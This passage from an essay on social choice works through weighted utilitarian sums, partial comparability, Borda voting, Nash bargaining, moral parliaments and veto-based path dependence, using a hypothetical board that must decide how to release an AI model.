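A smooth frontier has no such corner. Suppose the board instead chooses what share x of users gets the model, and Benefit's utility is 10√x while Safety's is 10√(1 − x). With equal weights, the best share is half. If the board accepts any w between 0.4 and 0.6, the best share runs from 31 to 69 per cent, and every share in between is undominated. Any range of weights, however narrow, leaves more than one answer. The same range of weights may therefore single out one policy when the board chooses among a few distinct packages, but leave it undecided when it sets a continuous quantity such as x.

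### Partial comparability

The set of weights shows how far the board can compare its members' utilities. Economists had mostly assumed that such comparisons were either fully possible or impossible. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that people often make judgements that require some comparability but not full comparability, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between none and full. The board can move towards full comparability by narrowing its set of weights.

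| Acceptable weights on Benefit | Pairs ranked | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (no comparison) | 1 of 6 | R, S, P |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 4 of 6 | S, P |
| 2/5 to 1/2 | 5 of 6 | S |
| exactly 0.45 (full comparison of units) | 6 of 6 | S |

Each row keeps the rankings in the row above and adds to them. In the third row the board can recommend S because it beats both P and L, even though the ranking is incomplete and the board still cannot rank P against L.

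Sen's usual example is Nero. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) suggests that nobody should find it hard to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Accepting this doesn't require an exact exchange rate between any two Romans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nero gained 10 units and each of 100,000 other people lost 1. The fire was worse overall if Nero's weight was less than 10,000 times the average weight of the others. Sen concludes that rather limited comparability is quite often enough for a social decision.

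"Quite often" seems right for some kinds of decisions people face but not for others. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) lists cases where crude comparisons suffice, such as moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. He also concedes that it is hard to say which of two people is happier when their circumstances are roughly equal. In his clear cases, one side has far more at stake or far more people. Benefit and Safety, by contrast, both have large stakes, and S wins only because it serves both fairly well.

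The comparisons also need a basis. Sen would rather base them on what people are able to do than on their feelings, because people in severe deprivation learn to be pleased by small things. Pivato answers the claim that comparing minds is meaningless by pointing to choices people make about their own futures. Someone who saves money expects her later self, whose tastes may be quite different, to get more out of it than she would now. If she can make that comparison, Pivato thinks it plausible that she can also make some comparisons with other people. This argument supports rough comparisons between similar minds better than it supports any particular range for w.

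Pivato also proves a result that strengthens the case for recommendations based on rough comparisons. He starts from a possibly incomplete ranking of personal situations, which include a person's psychology as well as her circumstances. He then ranks one policy above another if it would be better for somebody with an equal chance of being in each affected person's situation. Any collective ranking of lotteries that respects the Pareto condition, treats people interchangeably and satisfies mixture independence must agree with this ranking of policies wherever the latter compares two of them. So if this ranking puts one policy above all the others, every such collective ranking does too, even if they differ on pairs of policies that it leaves unranked.

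### Exchange rates agreed in pairs

A board of ten needs nine exchange rates to fix all its weights, and the ten members may struggle to agree on them together. In the 2008 version of their work, Shapley and Baucells show that the members can agree on these rates in pairs.

In this model, every subgroup of the board has its own preference, which may be incomplete, and the extended Pareto rule links these preferences. If two subgroups with no shared members both rank x at least as high as y, so does the combined group, and it ranks x strictly higher if either subgroup does. Adding members one by one gives the ordinary Pareto condition, so the extended rule is stronger. The rule seems reasonable if a subgroup's preference summarizes its members' interests, but less so if people change their views when they join a larger group.

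When two members can rank every pair of lotteries together, they have in effect agreed on an exchange rate between their utilities. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that one unit of utility for Ada counts as much as two for Ben, and Ben and Cleo agree that one unit for Ben counts as much as three for Cleo. The weights for Ada, Ben and Cleo are then 6, 3 and 1. One unit for Ada contributes 6, the same as two for Ben, and one unit for Ben contributes 3, the same as three for Cleo.

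Any utility function compatible with the trio's preference is a weighted sum of the three members' functions. Ada's and Ben's terms have to fit the preference those two already share, so their weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. For the same reason, Ben's and Cleo's weights are in the ratio 3 to 1. Only one set of proportions satisfies both ratios, so the trio's ranking is complete. In general, the agreed pairs have to connect all the members, which takes n − 1 pairs for n members.

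Ada and Cleo are not free to agree on some other rate. Suppose they settled on one unit for Ada being worth four for Cleo, instead of six. Consider three changes, each of which the trio must regard as neutral because the two people affected do and the third is indifferent:

1. Ada loses 1 unit and Ben gains 2.
2. Ben loses 2 units and Cleo gains 6.
3. Cleo loses 4 units and Ada gains 1.

Together the changes leave Ada and Ben where they started and Cleo 2 units better off. Mixture independence implies that the trio should be indifferent to the combined change, but the extended Pareto rule implies that the trio should prefer it. Shapley and Baucells call the requirement that rules out such inconsistent rates a "no arbitrage" condition, because a trader could profit from similarly inconsistent currency prices by trading in a circle.

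The result also requires the members' preferences to be sufficiently different. In Shapley and Baucells' version, no member's utility function may be a linear combination of two others', even with negative weights or an added constant. Without some such condition, it may be impossible to change one member's utility while holding the others' fixed, and then the separate parts of the weighted sum cannot be told apart.

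Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, relax the requirement about pairs by allowing subgroups of any size, as long as each has complete preferences and they overlap in a connected chain. In their example with seven members, the subgroups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 7} are enough to give the whole group a complete ranking, with a positive weight for every member. A board could therefore use working groups that have already learned to decide together, even if no two people in them could settle a rate between themselves.

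This requires a stronger condition on how much the members differ. Each member must have a preference between some pair of lotteries that leaves all the other members indifferent. Benefit and Safety meet this condition. Safety is indifferent between S and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of P and a 40 per cent chance of R, while Benefit scores S at 7 and the lottery at 4. Benefit is indifferent between S and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of R and a 30 per cent chance of P, while Safety scores S at 6 and the lottery at 3. The condition requires more outcomes than members, so a committee of four could not meet it with only four outcomes. Baucells and Samet give an example with four members in which the stronger condition fails, although Shapley and Baucells' weaker condition holds. Members 1 and 2 have complete preferences as a pair, and so do members 2, 3 and 4 as a trio, but the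 whole group's preferences are incomplete.

Under these theorems, the difficulty remains, but it now lies in getting pairs of members to agree on a rate. If Benefit and Safety cannot agree on one, it may help if each can agree on a rate with a third member, Auditor. The three together then have a complete ranking, even if Benefit and Safety alone would still have gaps, and those two are bound by a rate they never negotiated with each other.

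The uncertainty in rough agreements also multiplies along a chain. If Ada's unit is worth between 1 and 2 of Ben's, and Ben's between 2 and 3 of Cleo's, then Ada's could be worth anywhere from 2 to 6 of Cleo's. If ten board members are arranged in a line and each neighbouring pair agrees to within a factor of 2, the rate between the first and last members could vary by a factor of 512. If everyone instead agreed on a rate with the same colleague, no two members would be more than two steps apart and the factor would be at most 4. The theorem assumes exact rates, so it treats both arrangements alike, but a real board should prefer the second.

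### Undominated but never best

When the weights do not settle the matter, the board can still discard some options. It can keep every undominated option, or only those that come first under at least one acceptable weighting. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the second rule, which he called E-admissibility, for a person with several probability functions, who should choose only options with the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Here, weights on members replace the probabilities. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the two rules with several others and shows in a numerical example that the two can differ.

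Being undominated and being best under some weights are different properties for the board when only R, P and M (release to a few researchers) are available. M is undominated because R and P are each worse than M for one member. But M scores 4 for both members, so its weighted score is always 4, while R scores 10w and P scores 10 − 10w. The larger of these is never below 5, so M is not best under any weights.

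Comparing options two at a time cannot establish which are E-admissible. M is best when w is below 2/5 if the only alternative is R, and when w is above 3/5 if the only alternative is P. M is therefore E-admissible in each pair but not when all three options are available, because no weight satisfies both conditions.

If the board treats its set of weights as uncertainty about the one right exchange rate, it has a good reason to drop M, though it must still choose between R and P. If the members instead treat the weights as a standing disagreement between two people, M looks like a sensible compromise, because being best under some exchange rate matters less to people who have declined to set one. Maximin would rank M first, with a score of 4 against 0 for the others.

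Allowing lotteries removes the difference between the two rules. Both members prefer a fair coin toss between R and P to M, so the toss dominates M. In a diagram like Pivato's, the lotteries over R and P form the straight line between them, and M lies below that line. A compromise worth 6 to each member would lie above the line, so no lottery over R and P would dominate it, and it would be best for weights from 2/5 to 3/5.

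The same holds for any finite list of options once all lotteries over them are available, provided the set of acceptable weights is convex and closed. Every undominated option is then best under some acceptable weighting. The proof again uses the separating hyperplane theorem. If no available option or lottery improves on an option under all the weights, a hyperplane separates what is available from the improvements, and its slope gives weights under which the option is best.

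The proviso about limits matters when there are infinitely many options. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues show that if a set of probabilities excludes part of its boundary, comparing options in pairs may fail to identify those that are best under some probability in the set, even when all mixtures are available. An option can be unbeaten in every pairwise comparison and still be best only at the excluded limit. A board that accepts "any weight below one half" can avoid the problem by also accepting one half.

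Lotteries do not otherwise help the board to decide. A lottery's weighted score is an average of its prizes' scores, so a lottery can never beat its best prize, and adding lotteries never overturns a determinate recommendation. The max-min rule does not guarantee this, as the 1/11 lottery showed. Where there is no determinate recommendation, lotteries lengthen the list of candidates. Under unanimity on the original board, every lottery over P and S and every lottery over S and R is undominated, so three candidates become infinitely many. Anyone who follows Lederman's theory in refusing to rank the coin toss above M can also reject the coin toss as a reason for discarding M.

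### More members, more undominated options

Under the unanimity rule, if no member ranks two options equally, an undominated option stays undominated when another member joins. Adding members therefore never reduces the number of undominated options, and a simple model shows how fast that number grows.

Suppose two members each rank 100 options at random and independently. Go down the first member's ranking from the top. The option in place k is undominated only if the second member ranks it above all the k − 1 options before it, and the chance of that is 1 in k. The average number of undominated options is therefore

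1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

With a third member, the option in place k of the first ranking survives if none of the earlier options beats it in both of the other rankings. The chance of that is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k, and adding these chances for all 100 places gives an average of about 14.3 surviving options. Continuing in the same way gives the following averages.

| Members | Average number of undominated options out of 100 |
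|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

Requiring unanimity rules out most policies when a committee has two members, but almost none when it has ten. Members rarely all share the same favourite. The probability is 1 in 100 for two members and 1 in 10,000 for three.

Real preferences are not independent. If all the members had the same ranking, only one option would be undominated, and if two members had exactly opposite rankings, all 100 would be. Colleagues who share most of their aims should have fewer undominated options than the table suggests. But the options everybody dislikes have often been removed before a board sees its agenda, and those that remain tend to trade one member's concern against another's. Undecided members tend to increase the number of undominated options, because each of their utility functions counts as another member.

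Narrowing the range of weights helps because it in effect replaces the members with others who agree more. If the original board accepts weights on Benefit from 0.4 to 0.5, it ranks policies the same way as two imaginary moderates who apply the unanimity rule, one with a weight of 0.4 and the other with 0.5.

| Policy | Moderate at w = 0.4 | Moderate at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 5 |
| S | 6.4 | 6.5 |
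| L | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| P | 6 | 5 |

Benefit and Safety have opposite favourites, but both moderates rank S first. A larger board has one moderate for each corner of the weight set, so if ten members agree on a small weight set with three corners, their committee consists of three like-minded moderates.

### When the Pareto test rules out almost nothing

The counts so far concern separate options and mostly members with few gaps in their preferences. Economists often study how to divide goods among many people, where such gaps make it even harder to single out one option. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, starts from people whose choices depend on circumstances, such as what they already own or the date on which they choose. A common definition of their welfare says that someone prefers x to y only if she would do so in all these circumstances. Each person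 is then a committee of her possible selves under the unanimity rule, and her preferences have gaps where those selves disagree.

An allocation passes the Pareto test if no other available allocation is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose a product team and an audit team share a company's computing time and engineers. If the product team values an engineer at exactly 2,000 hours of computing time and the audit team values one at exactly 3,000, the current division fails the test, because both teams would gain if the product team traded an engineer to the audit team for 2,500 hours of computing time. The division passes only when both teams value an engineer equally, which is true of only a small fraction of the possible divisions.

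Now suppose the product team can only say that an engineer is worth between 1,000 and 3,000 hours, and the audit team can only say between 2,000 and 4,000. The product team is sure to gain from giving up an engineer only if it gets more than 3,000 hours, and the audit team is sure to gain from receiving one only if it gives fewer than 2,000. No number of hours satisfies both, and the same is true if the audit team gives up the engineer. The division therefore passes the test. Nearby divisions pass too, because moving a few hours or engineers shifts the two ranges only slightly, so they still overlap.

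Mandler proves that this holds generally. If the ranges overlap by some margin and change gradually with the division, every division close enough to the current one is also Pareto optimal, and in some cases every possible division is. The Pareto test then loses its usual role in policy analysis. For example, if a factory begins to pollute a little, the allocation that was optimal before remains optimal, so the test gives no reason to correct the harm.

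His remedy is to add up utilities for one kind of good at a time. People may be unable to weigh computing time against engineers but still know how much they would gain from extra computing time alone. A planner compares these gains between people within each group of goods, but need not compare the groups with each other. One allocation then ranks above another if it scores at least as high on every weighted sum compatible with her comparisons, and higher on at least one.

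Suppose the planner judges that x hours of computing time are worth √x to the product team and 2√x to the audit team. The total value of the computing time is largest when the audit team gets 80 per cent of it. If x engineers are worth √x to either team, each team should get half of them. This division is best whether an engineer is worth 1,000 hours or 4,000, so the planner doesn't have to decide between those figures. The planner's ranking still leaves many pairs of divisions unranked, such as one that gets only the computing time right and one that gets only the engineers right, but it places this division above all the others.

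There is a single best division if each person gains less from extra goods as she gets more, and if her utility for one group of goods does not depend on how much she has of another. The second assumption, which Mandler calls separability, is doubtful here, since engineers without computing time may achieve little. Without it there can be many best divisions, but far fewer than the Pareto test allows. Mandler measures the size of these sets by their dimension, roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently. With 5 goods and 100 people, the set of Pareto optimal allocations can have 495 dimensions, while the set of utilitarian optima has at most 4.

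The planner's division may occasionally conflict with a swap that everyone involved wants, because her weights may not match anyone's own. Mandler shows that, under his assumptions, these conflicts disappear once people's preferences have enough gaps, because there are then fewer swaps they all definitely want. The remedy depends on comparing different people's gains, and he accepts that gaps in preferences make such comparisons neither easier nor harder.

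A more serious limit for the board is that the method is for dividing things up. Mandler writes that it offers no help with other decisions that individuals do not know how to make, such as how much consumption to give up to reduce carbon pollution. Choosing whether to release a model or pause it is one of these other decisions, because the board cannot give Benefit the release and Safety the pause. If the board chooses S, though, it will have auditors' time and early access to divide, and the method could apply there.

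## Voting and bargaining inside a committee

Benefit and Safety cannot split a policy between them and may never agree on a range of weights, but they can still vote or bargain. Both procedures nearly always produce an answer, and neither requires comparing Safety's units with Benefit's. However, the result of a Borda count depends on which other options are on the agenda, and the result of Nash bargaining depends on what happens if the members fail to agree.

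### The Borda count

Under the voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the eighteenth century, each member gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

| Policy | Benefit | Safety | Total | Total without L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: release now | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| S: staged release with audits | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| L: limited release without audits | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |
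| P: one-year pause | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

S wins with 4 points, against 3 each for R and P. Suppose the board then strikes L from the agenda because both members prefer S to it. The other three policies now tie at 2 points each, because S loses a point from both members, while R loses one only from Benefit and P only from Safety. Including an option that nobody should choose therefore turned a tie into a win for S, which violates IIA.

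Members can exploit this. Suppose Benefit replaces L on the agenda with R′, an immediate release with a worse user manual, which both members rank just below R. R wins with 4 points, and S and P get 3 each. Safety could make P win the same way, by proposing a pause with some pointless drawback.

The count also treats every step in a ranking as equally large. It places S two-thirds of the way from Benefit's worst option to its best when L is on the agenda and halfway when L is not, but Benefit's choices among lotteries place S seven-tenths of the way.

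Gaps in a member's ranking complicate the scoring. Suppose L is gone and Safety prefers both S and P to R but cannot rank S against P. Safety then gives only 2 points while Benefit gives 3, and R ties with S on 2. If the board also subtracts a point from an option for each one a member ranks above it, S wins with 1, ahead of R with 0 and P with −1. The two scoring rules always agree when rankings are complete, so a board could easily adopt one without realising that it penalises undecided members.

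### Nash bargaining

Nash bargaining uses the members' utilities, not just their rankings. It also needs a disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the members get if they fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed setting aside every option or lottery that leaves someone below the disagreement point, and choosing from the rest the one with the largest product of gains:

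(Benefit's utility − Benefit's fallback) × (Safety's utility − Safety's fallback)

If failure to agree would give both members 0, R and P score 0, L scores 6 × 5 = 30 and S scores 7 × 6 = 42. No lottery scores higher, so the board chooses S. Tripling Safety's column, including the fallback, triples every product, so S still wins. Adding 100 to the column leaves the products unchanged, because the fallback also rises by 100.

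*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four axioms from which Nash derived his rule. Rescaling a member's utilities must not change the solution. The solution must pass the Pareto test. Members with identical utilities and fallbacks must end up equally well off. Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen must not change their choice. Bargaining theorists call this last axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name it shares with a different condition of Arrow's. The bargaining axiom ensures that the board still chooses S after striking L, as long as the disagreement point does not change.

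A lot depends on that point.

| Fallback | How it might arise | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | each member's worst result | S |
| (5, 5) | a coin toss between R and P | S with probability 55/56, otherwise P |
| (5, 0) | a rival releases a similar model | S with probability 5/6, otherwise R |
| (0, 10) | the model stays unreleased | P |
| (10, 0) | a contract forces a release | R |

In the third row, the rival's model gives Benefit half its maximum utility and Safety none. Choosing R with probability t and S otherwise gives Benefit a gain of 2 + 3t and Safety a gain of 6 − 6t. The product of these gains, 12 + 6t − 18t², peaks at 12.5 when t = 1/6, compared with 12 for S alone. Benefit gets a better deal because it has less to lose from a breakdown.

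In the fourth row, which is the board's actual position, there is no deal. Benefit would gain from any move away from the pause, but Safety would lose from any such move. Nash bargaining therefore doesn't help Benefit until somebody changes the fallback.

No policy delivers the first row's (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this combination of each member's worst result the anti-utopia point. If the board computes it from every option on the agenda, a dominated option can again decide the result. For example, adding a botched release worth −20 to Benefit and 0 to Safety lowers the fallback to (−20, 0). S then scores 27 × 6 = 162 and P scores 20 × 10 = 200, so the pause wins. Taking the worst results only from undominated options, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest, avoids this.

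Because the rule ignores the members' scales, it also ignores how much they care. A member who barely cares which policy wins has as much influence as one who cares a great deal. If a member does not care at all, the rule breaks down, because her gain is always zero and so the product of the members' gains is zero for every policy. The philosopher Hilary Greaves lists this as an open problem in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*.

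### Parliaments of moral theories

Philosophers have worked out these procedures in most detail for a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. She can treat each theory as a committee member and give it influence in proportion to her credence in it, which is how probable she thinks it is that the theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend adding up the theories' scores, weighted by credence, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness. This is the same weighted sum as before, and it too requires comparable scales.

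For theories that only rank options, MacAskill uses voting. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he explains a rule that multiplies each theory's Borda scores by the person's credence in that theory and adds up the results. As in ordinary Borda voting, adding a decoy option can change which option wins. Splitting one option into several near-copies also changes the scores. MacAskill tries to solve this second problem by giving options sizes, so that the copies together count no more than the original.

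Bostrom (2009) suggested a parliament in which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support before voting. He called this a kind of metaphor that leaves a good deal open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, fill in some of the details. Their delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, whose votes could otherwise produce an outcome the majority hates. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so their belief in the lottery can be stipulated.

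The threat of a lottery would lead Benefit and Safety to vote for S. If each voted for its favourite, a coin toss would decide between R and P, and both members prefer S to that toss. With unequal shares of the votes, both would still prefer S to the lottery as long as Benefit's share was between 40 and 70 per cent.

Newberry and Ord's example shows how much the recommendation can depend on the procedure. Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory on which only human welfare counts, 30 per cent in one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent in one that forbids pork but permits the other dishes.

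- If she follows the theory she finds most probable, she orders the pork pie.
- If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine (50 per cent).
- A Borda count weighted by credence also gives linguine.
- Newberry and Ord expect their parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. They think expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry too.

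Their prediction about the parliament seems doubtful. Delegates with 70 per cent of the votes prefer linguine to curry, another 20 per cent have no objection to either, and the remaining 10 per cent have little to offer in exchange. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict. But if two careful readers can disagree about what the delegates would agree on, Kira cannot yet use the parliament to decide what to eat.

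### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined negotiation with a formula. They use Nash's product but raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, so more probable theories count for more. With a fallback of (0, 0), a regulator unsure between Benefit's and Safety's outlooks would choose S whenever her credence in Benefit's is between 40 and 70 per cent, the same range as in the parliament.

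Nash bargaining gives odd results when there are only two options, because no compromise is available. Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably require her to refrain, because far more is at stake if eating meat is wrong. Under Nash bargaining, she should eat meat with 90 per cent probability.

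The same indifference to stakes protects her from fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets but has seen some evidence for a religion according to which her money could save a soul from eternal damnation. If the religion's stakes are high enough, they dominate any weighted sum, however small her credence. But multiplying the religion's utilities by a billion doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that the protection is incomplete, because the improbable theory can still determine the choice when the fallback is terrible according to the more probable one.

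The fallback between two theories is hard to define because nothing happens in the world when theories fail to agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose dividing the person's resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, with each share spent as its theory recommends. For someone torn between funding deworming pills and local soup kitchens, the fallback is to split the money. In another case, one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors contraception, and equal spending on both would achieve nothing by either theory's standards. Both theories place some value on malaria nets, so the Nash solution from that fallback spends everything on nets.

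A policy can't be divided among theories like a budget, so for choices like the board's, the three philosophers give each theory a lottery ticket instead. This leads back to the coin toss between R and P. If the theories find no deal to make, one version of the proposal lets the lottery decide, and another picks the option most likely to win it. The philosophers disagree about whether randomising is acceptable, for example when deciding whether to push a man in front of a trolley.

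### Separate decisions and package deals

Bargaining works better when there is more to trade, so the result can depend on how many decisions the members bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and in common-sense morality and faces two choices at once. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. The table lists the utilitarian score first.

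| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund the work on extinction, which nearly satisfies both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, she tosses a coin for each, and the four equally likely results average 0 for both theories.

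Voting on issues one by one can be worse still. Suppose three board members vote on three measures. Each measure gives two members 1 unit and takes 10 from the third, who is different each time. All three pass by two votes to one, and everyone ends up 8 units worse off than if none had passed. Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the Borda count and other methods that avoid comparing theories' scales can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse according to every theory she finds at all credible.

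Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament could avoid this by settling every decision of a lifetime at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should bundle all the decisions she can make now. Jenny can easily make both of her choices together, so she should. This seems sensible, though for a board it leaves a lot of power with whoever sets the agenda.

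Another worry is that Nash bargaining does not always favor splitting money between two causes, as many donors who are unsure about them want to do. It can support a split, but where each cause's value rises in proportion to the money spent, it ranks a split and a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the donors would be indifferent between the two. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to a weighted sum that first adjusts the theories' scores to have a similar spread. The version published in 2024, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves open which method is better.

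Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users explore these differences. Its delegates represent worldviews, each with its own values and attitude to risk, and they allocate money among charitable projects. Users choose the delegates and the decision method, with options including several kinds of voting, Nash bargaining, proportional spending, maximin and expected choiceworthiness. By keeping the same delegates and switching the method, users can see how much the recommendation depends on the method.

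### Letting undecided members follow the majority

Undecided members can also fill gaps in their preferences by listening to the others. Botan, Rey and Terzopoulou, in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2022), study groups that discuss one pair of options at a time. Anyone without a view on the pair adopts the majority view among those who have one, along with any preferences that follow from it by transitivity. By the end, everyone has a complete ranking. Ideally, this produces a consensus, such as a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one in pairwise votes.

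In their example, a committee of five is choosing a video-conferencing app. Two members prefer AppEar to C–nnect and have never used Bridge, two prefer Bridge to AppEar and have no view on C–nnect, and one knows none of the apps. After three rounds of discussion, all five rank Bridge first, AppEar second and C–nnect third. No member started with a preference between Bridge and C–nnect, so the group reached that ranking by combining what different members knew.

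The procedure can also destroy a consensus. Suppose five board members start with these views on R, S and P:

| Members | Views at the start |
|---|---|
| Two | prefer R to S; cannot rank P against either |
| Two | prefer both S and P to R; cannot rank S against P |
| One | prefers S to both R and P; cannot rank R against P |

S is the Condorcet winner, because it beats R by three votes to two and P by one vote to none. If the chair opens with S against P, the four members without a view follow the fifth, and S still wins. If the chair opens with R against P instead, the only two members with a view both prefer P, so the others adopt that preference. The first two members now rank P above R and R above S, so they must also rank P above S. When the board then compares P with S, P leads by two votes to one, the remaining two members join the majority, and P wins by four votes to one.

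Botan and colleagues prove that with three options, if there is a Condorcet winner at the start, there is always one at the end, though it may be a different option. With four or more options, there may be none at the end, and with five or more, the option that lost to every other at the start can end up beating them all. A Condorcet winner remains the winner if more than half the members rank it above everything else, or if each member sorts the options into tiers and has gaps only within a tier. The first two members in the example break the tier condition because P is not above both of the options they rank, below both, or level with both.

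Such failures were rare in simulations. Botan and colleagues generated five million random groups for each odd size from 1 to 25 members, with five options. Discussion almost always preserved an existing Condorcet winner and usually created one where there was none. It was less successful at producing a single option to which more than half the members preferred no other, and its success rate fell as groups grew. The researchers also tested the chair's power on 20,000 groups of 11 members with four options, trying all 46,080 possible orders of discussion. A chair could often preserve or create a consensus but could rarely destroy one or secure one for an option chosen in advance.

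Random preferences don't closely resemble those of a board, where gaps may cluster around the most contentious pairs. The procedure also does nothing for Benefit and Safety, whose preferences have no gaps. Among undecided members, it suits those who lack evidence, such as someone who has never used an app and can sensibly trust colleagues who have. It doesn't help a member who has all the evidence and still cannot weigh benefit against safety, because that member learns nothing from colleagues' votes.

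### Is a fair procedure enough?

A sceptic can object that these procedures bring back what the committee was meant to avoid, because a Borda total and a Nash product each assign one number to every option, as the utilitarian sum does. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the parliament tool, classes social welfare functions as non-democratic methods and voting and bargaining as democratic ones, but the difference between the two classes is small.

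Under Nash bargaining, the board acts as if each member's weight were proportional to 1 divided by that member's gain at the solution. With a fallback of (0, 0), the gains are 7 and 6, so Benefit's weight is 6/13, or about 0.46, well inside the range in which S wins. With a fallback of (5, 0), the gains are 2.5 and 5, so Benefit's weight is 2/3. R and S tie at that weight, which is why the board is willing to mix them. With a fallback of (5, 5), Benefit's weight is 4/11, where S and P tie. The board could not agree on a weight directly, but its choice of fallback determines one.

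Defenders can reply that a group does not need the correct weighting if it has a fair way to decide. The best-known argument for this is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice. For two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds in the right direction when votes change. Majority rule assumes nothing about anyone's utilities, and a member who loses a vote can still accept that the others treated her fairly.

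With more options, fairness no longer determines a single rule. The same entry mentions similar theorems for pairwise majority voting and for plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. These two rules can choose different winners. Suppose two of five members rank R, S, P, two rank P, S, R, and one puts S first. S beats each rival by three votes to two, but plurality voting puts it last. Bargaining has the same difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last axiom and obtained a rule that gives each member the same fraction of her maximum possible gain. Their rule, starting from (0, 0), chooses the same lottery as the max-min rule, with a 1/11 chance of P.

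The reply is also stronger for people than for theories. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* observes that moral questions are hard enough for intelligent people reasoning in good faith to reach different answers, and that this difficulty causes both one person's doubts about morality and the disagreements between people. But a theory that loses a vote in Kira's head has not been treated unfairly, so she needs some other reason to prefer one procedure to another. Safety, by contrast, could fairly complain if Benefit packed the agenda with decoys, and Benefit could complain about a fallback that gives Safety everything it wants for as long as the talks last.

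Fairness is most convincing when the members agree on the procedure, the fallback and the agenda rules before they know which policies they will face. Benefit and Safety can no longer do that because they already know the scores of every policy in the table. If one proposes bargaining from (0, 0) and the other from the pause, their argument over the fallback is still an argument about S and P.

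## Committees that decide repeatedly

A board seldom sees all its options at once. A regulator proposes an audit scheme in March, a partner asks for early access in June, and each time the board compares the proposal with the policy already in force. Under the rule in *Why Subagents?*, such a committee accepts a change only if no member's utility falls, so each member can veto any change that would make it worse off.

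### Why the starting point matters

On the original board, the veto rule works out as follows if the board can receive every offer.

| Policy in force | Benefit | Safety | Changes the board accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: release now | 10 | 0 | none |
| S: staged release with audits | 7 | 6 | none |
| L: limited release without audits | 6 | 5 | to S |
| P: one-year pause | 0 | 10 | none |

Two boards with the same members and rankings can keep different policies indefinitely if one started at P and the other at R. The veto rule therefore favours any member who likes the status quo.

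The order of the offers matters too, and accepting every improvement as it comes can be worse for everyone than planning ahead. Suppose the company will lose the model unless the board adopts some policy, and each member scores that loss at −1. Both members will then accept any of the four policies. If offers keep arriving in random order, each of the four has a ¼ chance of coming first. The board stays at R or P if either comes first, and otherwise ends up at S. The average score is 6 for Benefit and 5.5 for Safety. Both would do better by turning down R and P and waiting for S, which gives them 7 and 6.

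In 2019, Wentworth saw this path dependence as a realistic feature of committees, because markets have it too. Traders exchange goods whenever nobody involved loses, and an efficient market offers outsiders no free profit. But a market doesn't generally have a utility function, or as economists say, a "representative agent". Suppose cautious traders sell shares to bold ones at the top of a boom, and the price then falls back to where it began. The cautious traders now have more of the money, so total demand for shares and bonds will differ from what it was at the same prices before the boom. The distribution of wealth is a hidden part of the market's state, and the market can't prefer one distribution to another, because the traders who would lose from a change won't agree to it.

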